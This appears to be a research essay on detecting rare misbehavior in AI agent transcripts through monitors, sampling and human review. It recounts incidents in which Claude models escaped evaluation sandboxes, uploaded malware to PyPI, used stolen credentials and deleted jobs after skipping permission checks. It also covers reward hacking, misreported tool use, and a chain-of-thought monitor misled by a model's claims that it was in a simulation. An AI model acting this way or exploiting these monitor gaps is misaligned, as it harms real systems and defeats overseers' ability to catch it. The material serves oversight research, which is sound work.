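At 0.2%, even a perfect monitor would detect only one misbehaving run every 25 weeks. According to the commentary, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in this part of the traffic.

The rates mean something different if the company samples single calls to the model instead of whole runs. One Anthropic run in which the model attacked real systems had 1,881 actions. If each action was one call and the company sampled each call independently with probability 0.2%, it would have a 98% chance of sampling at least one. But it would have only a 28% chance of sampling at least one of the roughly 165 actions in which the model did the most serious damage. A monitor that reads the prompt might still find evidence of the damage in a later call.

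Sampling is also an expensive way to catch rare cases. At 10 cents per transcript, a language model could read a random 0.2% of the developer's million transcripts for $200 and, with 80% sensitivity, flag an average of 0.032 cases a week. The running example's two-stage system costs about $2,000 and flags 15.2, which is 475 times as many cases for about ten times the price.

According to the commentary, a second stage at Anthropic removes false positives from the two monitors' output and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers for manual review. This is close to OpenAI's 46 moderate alerts a week. Calculating the precision of either stage would require knowing how many runs the monitors flagged and how many of the 50 the researchers confirmed.

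The 50 may be all the runs above a fixed cut-off, or only as many as the researchers have time to review. If time is the limit, the runs ranked just below them could include serious cases that go unreviewed.

In one incident in the August report, the monitors had nothing to rank because Anthropic neither logged the employee's AI use nor covered it with offline monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

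The August report argues, in part, that a model with severe and pervasive misalignment would probably have revealed itself by now. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic overlooked about 141,000 runs with unintended internet access, including three hacking incidents, until events at OpenAI prompted a review. This objection is strong because a lack of alarms is evidence of good behavior only for traffic where an alarm could have gone off.

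Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward, although it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. The company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

The same post describes another pipeline, in which Anthropic monitors the environments it uses to train models, because a model can learn to cheat in a badly built one. By the spring of 2026, problems were appearing faster than people could judge and fix them. During a month-long freeze in April, the company flagged over 10% of its environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. In some cases, reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training. This happened even though problems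 were thousands of times more common in these environments than misbehavior is in the running example.

### Eleven months of contractors' chats

Anthropic also had to search old traffic for misuse by people. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on its models could use them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flags, so nobody noticed. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models during that period.

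When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 classify the transcripts it had kept. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts that were not part of deliberate testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in any of them. That is about one flag for every 2.1 million exchanges. The rate per transcript searched could be higher, because a transcript may hold several exchanges and Anthropic could search only the transcripts it had kept.

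All 62 flags appear to have been false alarms, which would make the classifier's precision zero. Even an excellent classifier could have zero precision if there was nothing to find, so it matters more how much this one would have caught if there had been. Anthropic's probe-based classifier system, described earlier, refused 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate it would have stopped about 66,000 of the contractors' exchanges, roughly a thousand times as many as the retrospective scan flagged. The traffic was different and the scan looked only for biology, but a gap this large suggests that the scan may have used a much stricter standard for flagging, and so would have missed more.

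Anthropic's best argument is that a contractor would need weeks of repeated help to make real progress toward a biological weapon. If a scan caught only 10% of such exchanges and its errors were independent, it would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50. But the errors might not be independent, because someone who found a harmless-sounding way to ask would probably use it every time. A scan that missed the first exchange could therefore miss all 50.

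### A search of 481 million transcripts

In the largest search, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30, it disclosed that the scan had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access. One incident comprised four runs and the other two were one run each, so the scan found six misbehaving runs, or about 1 in 23,500.

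To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the transcripts to scan, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found these runs in August while collecting material for METR. When it scanned them, it discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The first scan missed the fourth incident because that run was not among the 141,000 transcripts selected, so neither a better ranking nor a lower cut-off would have helped the scan find it. Narrowing the search did help in another way, since misbehavior was far more common in the selected transcripts than in Anthropic's traffic as a whole. But choosing which transcripts to scan is itself a first stage of review and, like any first stage, it needs high sensitivity.

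Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including all those of its Frontier Red Team, as well as training runs, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A simple filter flagged transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed all the flagged transcripts.

| Stage | Transcripts | Share of the total | Runs from the four incidents |
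|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | 481 million | 100% | 7, or 1 in 69 million |
| Passed by the filter to Claude | 9.2 million | 1.9% | 7, or 1 in 1.3 million |

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The table assumes that the filter kept all seven runs. If so, it raised the odds of misbehavior about 52-fold, because it kept only 1.9% of the other transcripts. At the running example's price of 10 cents per transcript, having Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that the filter kept would cost $920,000, compared with $48 million for all 481 million.

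Even after the filter, the base rate was far lower than in the running example. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read, which would take almost a year at 200 a week. Keeping the total to 200 false alarms would require a false-positive rate of about 0.002%. The number of transcripts that Claude passed on to people, and the number they read, would show how strict its standard was. If it was very strict, the absence of new cases would be less reassuring.

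Finding four of four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence of high sensitivity. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 100%, and a search that caught 75% of such incidents would find all four about 32% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the incidents when it designed the search, so they were an easier test than unknown incidents would be.

The result applies only to misbehavior that leaves signs of internet access. An agent that quietly weakened a safety test inside Anthropic's own code might never mention a public address, in which case the filter would have removed its transcript before it reached Claude. The search is fairly good evidence that there were few other break-ins like the known ones, but it is almost no evidence about sabotage in general.

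### The incident that newer monitors would have missed

The most serious of the four incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, in an exercise to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security vendor's live database. During most of the incident, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

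Anthropic later tested its new offline monitors, which read the chain of thought and look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed this one. Monitors that read the chain of thought usually do better than monitors that see only actions, but here the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, and therefore to treat the attack as harmless.

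Lowering the cut-off would not solve the problem, because such a monitor gives many harmless transcripts the same score. Suppose the developer in the running example has 20,000 transcripts a week from exercises that really are simulated, in which an agent attacks a fictional target and notes that nothing is real. A monitor that excuses simulated attacks gives all of these, and the real attack, a 2 out of 10. Lowering the cut-off to 2 would flag the real attack along with all 20,000 harmless transcripts, and a reviewer who picked 200 of the flagged transcripts at random would have about a 1% chance of reading it. If the model insisted more strongly than usual that the real attack was simulated, its transcript could rank below the harmless ones.

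The scores are in the wrong order, so recalibrating them would not help either. The monitor needs information that distinguishes real attacks from simulated ones. The filter in the large search had such information, because a public IP address in a tool result is there regardless of what the model writes about it.

In an experiment, Anthropic researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly described a result that way only three times, in about 1% of its actions. A monitor that read tool results without the agent's reasoning might therefore have ranked the transcript much higher. The experiment doesn't settle this, because a useful monitor must also give low scores to results from exercises that really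 are simulated. Anthropic used language models to classify many of its results, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates because a grader's calibration affects comparisons less.

The model's written statements were also a poor guide to its next actions. Anthropic reran it from a point just before it committed to uploading the malicious software and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it still went ahead with actions outside the exercise in about 45%, much as before. It reliably abandoned the original upload route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. A monitor that raises its score when the model doubts it is in a simulation, and lowers it when the model is confident that it is, would score the reruns with added evidence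 much higher than those without, although the model acted about the same in both.

Monitors that judge the actions themselves did better. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block attempts to probe or escape a test environment and any unexpected internet access, caught this kind of behavior reliably. The cyber classifiers on its commercial model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. However, evaluators switch off the cyber classifiers in evaluations like these because the exercises require the model to attack something.

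People can make the same mistake as the offline monitor. In its July 30 report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. After rerunning the model and examining its activations, the company concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward continuing the task. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its staff already had the right transcript, so a better ranking would not have prevented the error.

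## How reliable are reviewers when almost every case is harmless?

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers have a fixed chance of recognizing misbehavior, but experiments on other kinds of search suggest that this chance falls as the target becomes rarer.

### The low-prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial version of airport baggage screening, volunteers searched a series of images for targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a similar experiment, which Wolfe describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers missed about 20% of the guns and knives in X-rays of luggage when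 there were 20 threats in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000.

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target but had no consistent effect on how well they could tell targets from other things. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The average effect may be overestimated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Few of the studies used targets rarer than 1%. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses among their 60 participants to mind wandering.

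In the best test with professionals, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. They spread these cases over nine months so that only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the session.

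The two settings differed in more than prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole increase in missed cancers. In the standard model of such decisions, a reader reports cancer when a scan looks suspicious enough, and readers require more suspicion when cancer is rare. False positives fell from 27% in the session to 20% in the clinic. Raising the threshold enough to explain that drop would have increased missed cancers only to about 17%. The rest of the increase could be due to some other difference between a clinic and an experiment, or to chance, because the clinic's miss rate comes from 50 readings and has a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 45%.

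People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* shows that players of the game Airport Scanner spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who often find faked test results could therefore still overlook sabotage if sabotage is much rarer.

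Not every experiment shows the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

### People reading AI transcripts

In the running example, about 1 in 13 transcripts that reach reviewers after the two automated stages contains misbehavior, compared with a base rate of 1 in 50,000. If the monitors' false alarms are slightly correlated, the rate among reviewed transcripts is about 1 in 100. A better ranking may therefore both bring reviewers more cases of misbehavior and make them more alert to each one. But 1 in 13 is still rare enough to make reviewers miss cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found in one experiment that people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of cases contained one.

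Judging a transcript is more like sorting items into categories than searching a bag for a knife, and rarity can have the opposite effect on sorting. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied smoothly from one category to another. When one category became rarer and participants got no feedback on their answers, they began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. A reviewer who rarely sees sabotage might likewise start counting careless mistakes as sabotage.

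No published study seems to vary how common misbehavior is in AI transcripts and measure how much of it people miss. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes significant gaps in the evidence on human oversight of AI in general, where most experiments use only artificial tasks. The few recent studies of people checking agents' work are discouraging. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

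How well reviewers agree depends on what they are asked to judge. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators labeled single actions by computer-using agents as aligned or misaligned, with a kappa of 0.84. (Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.) In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts judged whether phone-using agents had acted safely and agreed on 85% of representative cases, with a kappa of 0.75.

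Agreement was much weaker in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), where 247 people spent 10 to 40 minutes on each transcript and answered yes-or-no questions about how one agent had influenced another. Pairs who read the same transcript gave the same answer 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. When two readers disagreed, one of them had to be wrong, so readers were wrong at least 16% of the time on average. Judging deception or sabotage is probably more like this task than like judging a single click.

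### If reviewers recognize 70% of the cases they read

Without a direct measurement of how often transcript reviewers miss misbehavior, we can use the 30% of cancers missed in the Boston clinic as a rough guess. The two monitors in the running example send reviewers 15.2 of the week's 20 misbehaving transcripts.

| What happens to the 20 cases | Average per week |
|---|---|
| The monitors don't pass them on | 4.8 |
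| Reviewers read them and see nothing wrong | 4.6 |
| Reviewers recognize them | 10.6 |

The developer catches 53% of the misbehavior, and reviewers miss almost as many cases as the monitors do. The same reviewers would catch 14 cases if the monitors were perfect. They would catch just as many with the existing monitors if their recognition rate rose from 70% to 92%, so training reviewers could help as much as perfecting the monitors.

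The developer records the 4.6 overlooked cases as harmless, so the precision it calculates from reviewers' verdicts is 5.5% instead of the true 7.8%. If it trains the next monitor on those verdicts, the monitor may learn to give low scores to transcripts like the overlooked ones.

Reviewers can also mistake harmless transcripts for misbehavior. If they do this with 5% of the 180 harmless transcripts, they confirm nine false cases a week alongside the 10.6 real ones. A reviewer's confirmation should therefore lead to an investigation before anyone retrains a model or reports an incident.

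### Alert overload in hospitals

A weak score can burden the people who must act on it, as hospitals have learned. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, built a model that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before University of Michigan researchers published an independent test in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

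Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the cut-off they studied, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Patients with an alert had roughly double the usual odds of sepsis. Correct alerts often came too late to help. Only 183 of the 6,971 stays with an alert, or 1 in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

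The university attributes the gap partly to Epic's decision, when it built the model, to define the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. A monitor trained on misbehavior that staff have already noticed could have the same fault.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model ranks patients much better, yet most of its alerts are still false. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, precision was 13% to 26%. To catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts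 but couldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one hospital and 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100. A patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert only at the first. Each hospital therefore has to find its own cut-off, as a developer would have to for each source of traffic.

Neither study measured whether clinicians began to ignore the alerts, so both are better evidence of the burden than of its effect on people. When an AI developer's reviewers work through a ranked list, overload is more likely to make them read hurriedly than ignore flags. If managers respond to a large number of flags by asking for 1,000 reviews a week from staff who can do 200 properly, each transcript gets a fifth of the time it needs.

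### A ranking that helped

Sweden's MASAI trial is the best evidence that a risk score can help human readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

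| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI group needed 44.2% less screen reading, or about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) give the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which cover cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The AI group's rate of these cancers was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance. The ratio of the two groups' rates was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not show that the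 AI group's rate was lower.

The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the ranking and how much came from the marks on the scans. Screening for breast cancer is also much easier than looking for sabotage. About 8 in 1,000 women in the AI group had cancer, which is 400 times the base rate in the running example. Doctors can settle a suspicious scan with a biopsy, and many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, so researchers could count the misses, whereas sabotage may never come to light. At least one radiologist also read every scan, however low its score, and the developer would need 5,000 times as many reviewers to do the same.

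### Inserting test cases

Airport screening machines project images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags, then show screeners whether they responded correctly. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes three purposes for this: making threats more common, giving screeners feedback and measuring their performance. A developer could likewise add known cases of misbehavior to the review list, which would also help it estimate how many cases reviewers miss.

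Laboratory results give some support to inserting known targets among the cases people review. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets in 2007, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was an occasional burst of trials with many targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that scattering known targets, with feedback, among the ordinary trials reduced misses. But the benefit depended on how often the known targets were the same kind as the one people missed, so inserting examples of data theft may do little to help reviewers detect sabotage. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading.

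Feedback has to be selective. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in experiments that gave feedback after every trial, probably because people who see a long series of confirmed harmless cases come to expect nothing else. Misleading feedback can cause the opposite error, as in one mammography task where people reported too many cancers when feedback exaggerated how many they had missed. A developer that tried this would be deceiving its own staff and would probably get more false confirmations.

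Inserted test cases also use up review slots. If they take 20 of the 200 slots, about 17% of the transcripts reviewers read contain misbehavior, up from 8%. But reviewers have room for only 180 of the 195 transcripts that the monitors pass on. If they drop 15 at random, their recognition rate has to rise from 70% to 76% to catch as many real cases as before.

Making the cases takes work as well. Evans and colleagues had to invent names, identity numbers and records for theirs, and keep these cases out of the hospital's official results. A developer with five real cases of sabotage can't reuse them for long, because reviewers will remember them. Reviewers may also learn to spot constructed cases by their style.

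### Double reading

If two reviewers each recognize 70% of cases independently, at least one of them recognizes 91%. But reading each transcript twice would leave room for only 100 of the 195 transcripts. If those 100 were chosen at random, the reviewers would catch 7.1 cases a week instead of 10.6.

The MASAI approach of saving the second reading for the highest scores works better. Let q be the chance that a reviewer recognizes misbehavior, p the chance that a transcript near the top of the list contains it, and p′ the chance for one near the bottom. A second reading of the first transcript adds p × (1 − q) × q expected catches, because it helps only if the first reader missed something. A first reading of the second transcript adds p′ × q. The second reading is the better use of time if

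p / p′ > 1 / (1 − q).

With q = 0.7, the transcript near the top must be at least 3.3 times as likely to contain misbehavior. The developer can estimate this ratio from past reviews without calibrated scores. The ratio would be right even if reviewers missed 30% of the cases, as long as they missed the same share in both parts of the list.

It is optimistic to assume that reviewers miss cases independently. A second reviewer would probably catch little of the subtle sabotage that the first missed, such as the flaws that every auditor overlooked in the study by Shenoy and colleagues.

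The rule for combining verdicts matters too. If each reviewer independently misses 60% of cases, a majority vote of three misses 65%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* likewise reports that collecting more judgments did not reduce misses once individuals missed more than half of cases. Acting when either of two reviewers sees misbehavior does reduce misses, but if each wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts, the pair flags almost 10%, and someone then has to settle the disagreements.

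### Hiding the score

A reviewer who knows that the monitor gave a transcript a 9 may look harder for misbehavior, or may simply agree with the monitor. Either way, the verdict is no longer an independent check. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. Even if the scores are hidden, reviewers who read from the top of the list can infer a transcript's score from its position, so the developer would have to select the 200 highest-ranked transcripts first and then shuffle them.

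Hiding the monitor's explanation takes more reviewer time. A monitor that points to a suspicious passage can save hours in a transcript of millions of tokens. If reviewers need twice as long without it, they can read only half as many transcripts, and even raising their recognition rate from 70% to 100% would not make up for the loss. MASAI's radiologists did well when they could see the AI's marks. For short transcripts, the developer could have reviewers record a first verdict before they see the explanation and then let them revise it. For very long ones, it makes more sense to show the suspicious passage at once and keep blind reading for a small sample.

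## How can missed misbehavior be estimated?

Reviewers who read only the top of a ranking can measure the monitor's precision but not its sensitivity, which also depends on the misbehavior ranked too low for them to see.

### Why a monitor can appear to miss nothing

Suppose 10 of the week's 20 misbehaving transcripts are among the 200 top-ranked transcripts that reviewers read, and the reviewers recognize all 10. The developer then knows of 10 cases, all in the top 200, so the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 50%. If only 2 of the 20 cases had been in the top 200, the developer would know of only those 2, and sensitivity would still appear to be 100%.

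Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when doctors order the definitive examination mainly for patients who screened positive. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. The correction requires definitive results for some patients who screened negative, and it assumes that doctors chose whom to examine using only the screening result and other recorded facts.

The correction is easiest to see with a common kind of misbehavior. A monitor reads 10,000 coding sessions and flags 1,000. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find 100 cases. They also read a random 900 of the 9,000 unflagged sessions and find nine more. Dividing 100 by the 109 known cases gives a sensitivity of 92%. But the reviewers read only a tenth of the unflagged sessions, so the nine cases suggest about 90 in total, and the corrected sensitivity is 100/190, or 53%. If the reviewers had picked unflagged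 sessions that looked odd, they would probably have found more than nine cases, and multiplying by ten would overstate the number missed.

Verification bias also favors the monitor a developer already has. For example, a new monitor might put eight of the ten known cases in its top 200, along with six of the ten that nobody has found. It would catch 14 cases, four more than the old monitor. Yet on the known cases it would score 80% and the old monitor would score 100%, because the old monitor's ranking determined which cases became known.

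### The rule of three

The most direct way to estimate missed misbehavior is to have reviewers audit a random sample of transcripts, regardless of their scores. But when misbehavior is rare, finding none in the sample proves little about how much was missed.

If the base rate is π, the chance that n random transcripts include no misbehavior is (1 − π)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × π is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If reviewers find no misbehavior in n random transcripts, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the base rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

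| Clean random reviews | Upper limit on the base rate | Cases this allows in a million | Time at 200 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 1.5 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 15 weeks |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 20 | 14 years |

In the running example, the 14-year audit would probably find at least one case of misbehavior. At a true rate of 20 in a million, 150,000 transcripts would contain three cases on average.

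The table also assumes that reviewers recognize all the misbehavior they read. If they recognize only 70%, the upper limit becomes 3/(0.7n). Finding no misbehavior in 300 reviews is then consistent with a base rate as high as 1.4%, and bounding the rate at 20 in a million takes about 214,000 reviews. Regularly reading a small random sample is still useful because it can reveal common misbehavior that the monitor misses and may show that the traffic has changed.

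A language model can read far more responses than people can. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) at OpenAI had a model judge about 100,000 responses from each of several models. They note that a sample of this size has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a behavior that occurs in 0.003% of responses. The rule of three uses the same arithmetic to bound a behavior's rate when a sample contains no instances of it.

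At 10 cents per transcript, the developer could have a language model read 150,000 random transcripts for $15,000. With a false-positive rate of 0.9%, the model would flag about 1,350 harmless transcripts, which would take the reviewers almost seven weeks to check. The estimate would also leave out any misbehavior that the model can't recognize, which may include the same cases the monitor misses.

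### Sampling by score band

The developer can review fewer transcripts by sampling more heavily where misbehavior is more likely. It divides the ranking into bands, has reviewers read a known share of each at random, and scales up the number of cases found to estimate the total in each band. If reviewers read one in ten transcripts in a band, each case they find counts as ten.

The estimate is correct on average even if the monitor's scores are uncalibrated or poor, because the weights depend only on each transcript's chance of selection, which the developer sets. But the method saves reviews only if the monitor ranks much of the misbehavior near the top.

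This table applies it to the 20 cases in the running example, spread through the ranking as in the earlier discussion of cut-offs.

| Place in the ranking | Share read | Reviews | Each case found counts as | Real cases | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | All | 200 | 1 | 10 | 0% |
| 201 to 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 900 | 2 | 4 | 6% |
| 2,001 to 20,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,800 | 10 | 3 | 73% |
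| 20,001 to 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 1,000 | 3 | 99.7% |

For the first 20,000 places, the plan takes 2,900 reviews and gives an estimate with a standard error of about 5.6 cases. A simple random sample from the same 20,000 transcripts would need about 7,100 reviews to be as precise.

The method is unreliable in the lowest band. Over many audits the estimates would average 20, but nearly every audit would miss all three cases in that band and estimate zero there. About one audit in 330 would find a case and add 1,000 to the estimate. By the rule of three, if 980 reviews find no cases, the 95% upper bound is about 3,000 cases in the band. If the most dangerous misbehavior is sabotage that the monitor scores low, it falls where this method works worst.

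Large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly confirm one in 1,000 harmless transcripts, they will make about one such error in the lowest band, and it will count as 1,000 cases. The developer should thoroughly investigate any confirmed case in that band before applying the weight. Weighting cannot account for transcripts the company never logged, because they have no chance of being selected.

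### Searching for rare behavior at OpenAI

OpenAI has developed a sampling method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data for safety evaluations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a logistic classifier is a simple formula that turns that list into a score with very little computation. In recursive methods of this general kind, a model that needs much more computation labels a batch of examples, the researchers fit the classifier to those labels, and the classifier then helps choose the next batch.

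A search like this can find many more examples of misbehavior than random sampling for the same money. But it doesn't measure how common misbehavior is unless the researchers record each example's chance of selection, as with the score bands. The search may also keep returning to regions where it has already found misbehavior and miss other kinds.

OpenAI has also tried to forecast a model's misbehavior before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a random sample of de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. A language model then graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers used the share of bad responses to forecast the rate after release. In principle, such a forecast could supply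 the total number of cases needed to estimate sensitivity. If it predicts 50 cases in a million and reviewers confirm only 10, about 40 are unaccounted for.

When the rate of a type of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly forecast the direction 84% of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. The simulation's forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

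Williams and colleagues greatly underestimated the rate of calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An error of that size would reduce the estimate in the running example from 20 cases to one, and a developer that had already caught ten would conclude that it had missed none. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

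These comparisons do not test the grader, because the researchers used the same one before and after release. If it can't recognize some kind of misbehavior, both the forecast and the "real" rate leave it out. The grader also needs a very low false-positive rate to measure rare behavior. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, it would add 10 per 100,000 to every rate, which is six times the forecast for calculator hacking.

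Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate tool responses in about 120,000 transcripts of coding agents used by OpenAI's staff. At first, a second model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the first model could consult the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services.

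Outside researchers can't get such records, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. On average, the method's forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real rates. For six kinds of misbehavior related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, so these chats are a poor substitute for long agent runs.

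Even a perfectly realistic simulation can miss rare misbehavior if its sample is too small. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million (the chance that it will is about 10%). They suggest that future versions could sample more heavily where misbehavior is likely and then correct for the oversampling, as with the score bands.

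*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies a similar idea to the model itself. Its method creates unsafe versions of a model, which give harmful answers more often, and samples from them. This is importance sampling, so the method weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give has a weight of 1/1,000. The method estimates how often a model would answer a given request harmfully, so it could help predict rare behavior, but it can't show what existing transcripts contain.

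### Constructed attacks

Developers usually estimate a monitor's sensitivity by making transcripts that contain misbehavior and counting how many the monitor flags. According to GovAI, both OpenAI and Anthropic assess their offline monitoring this way. The developer knows the right answer for every transcript and can make as many as it needs.

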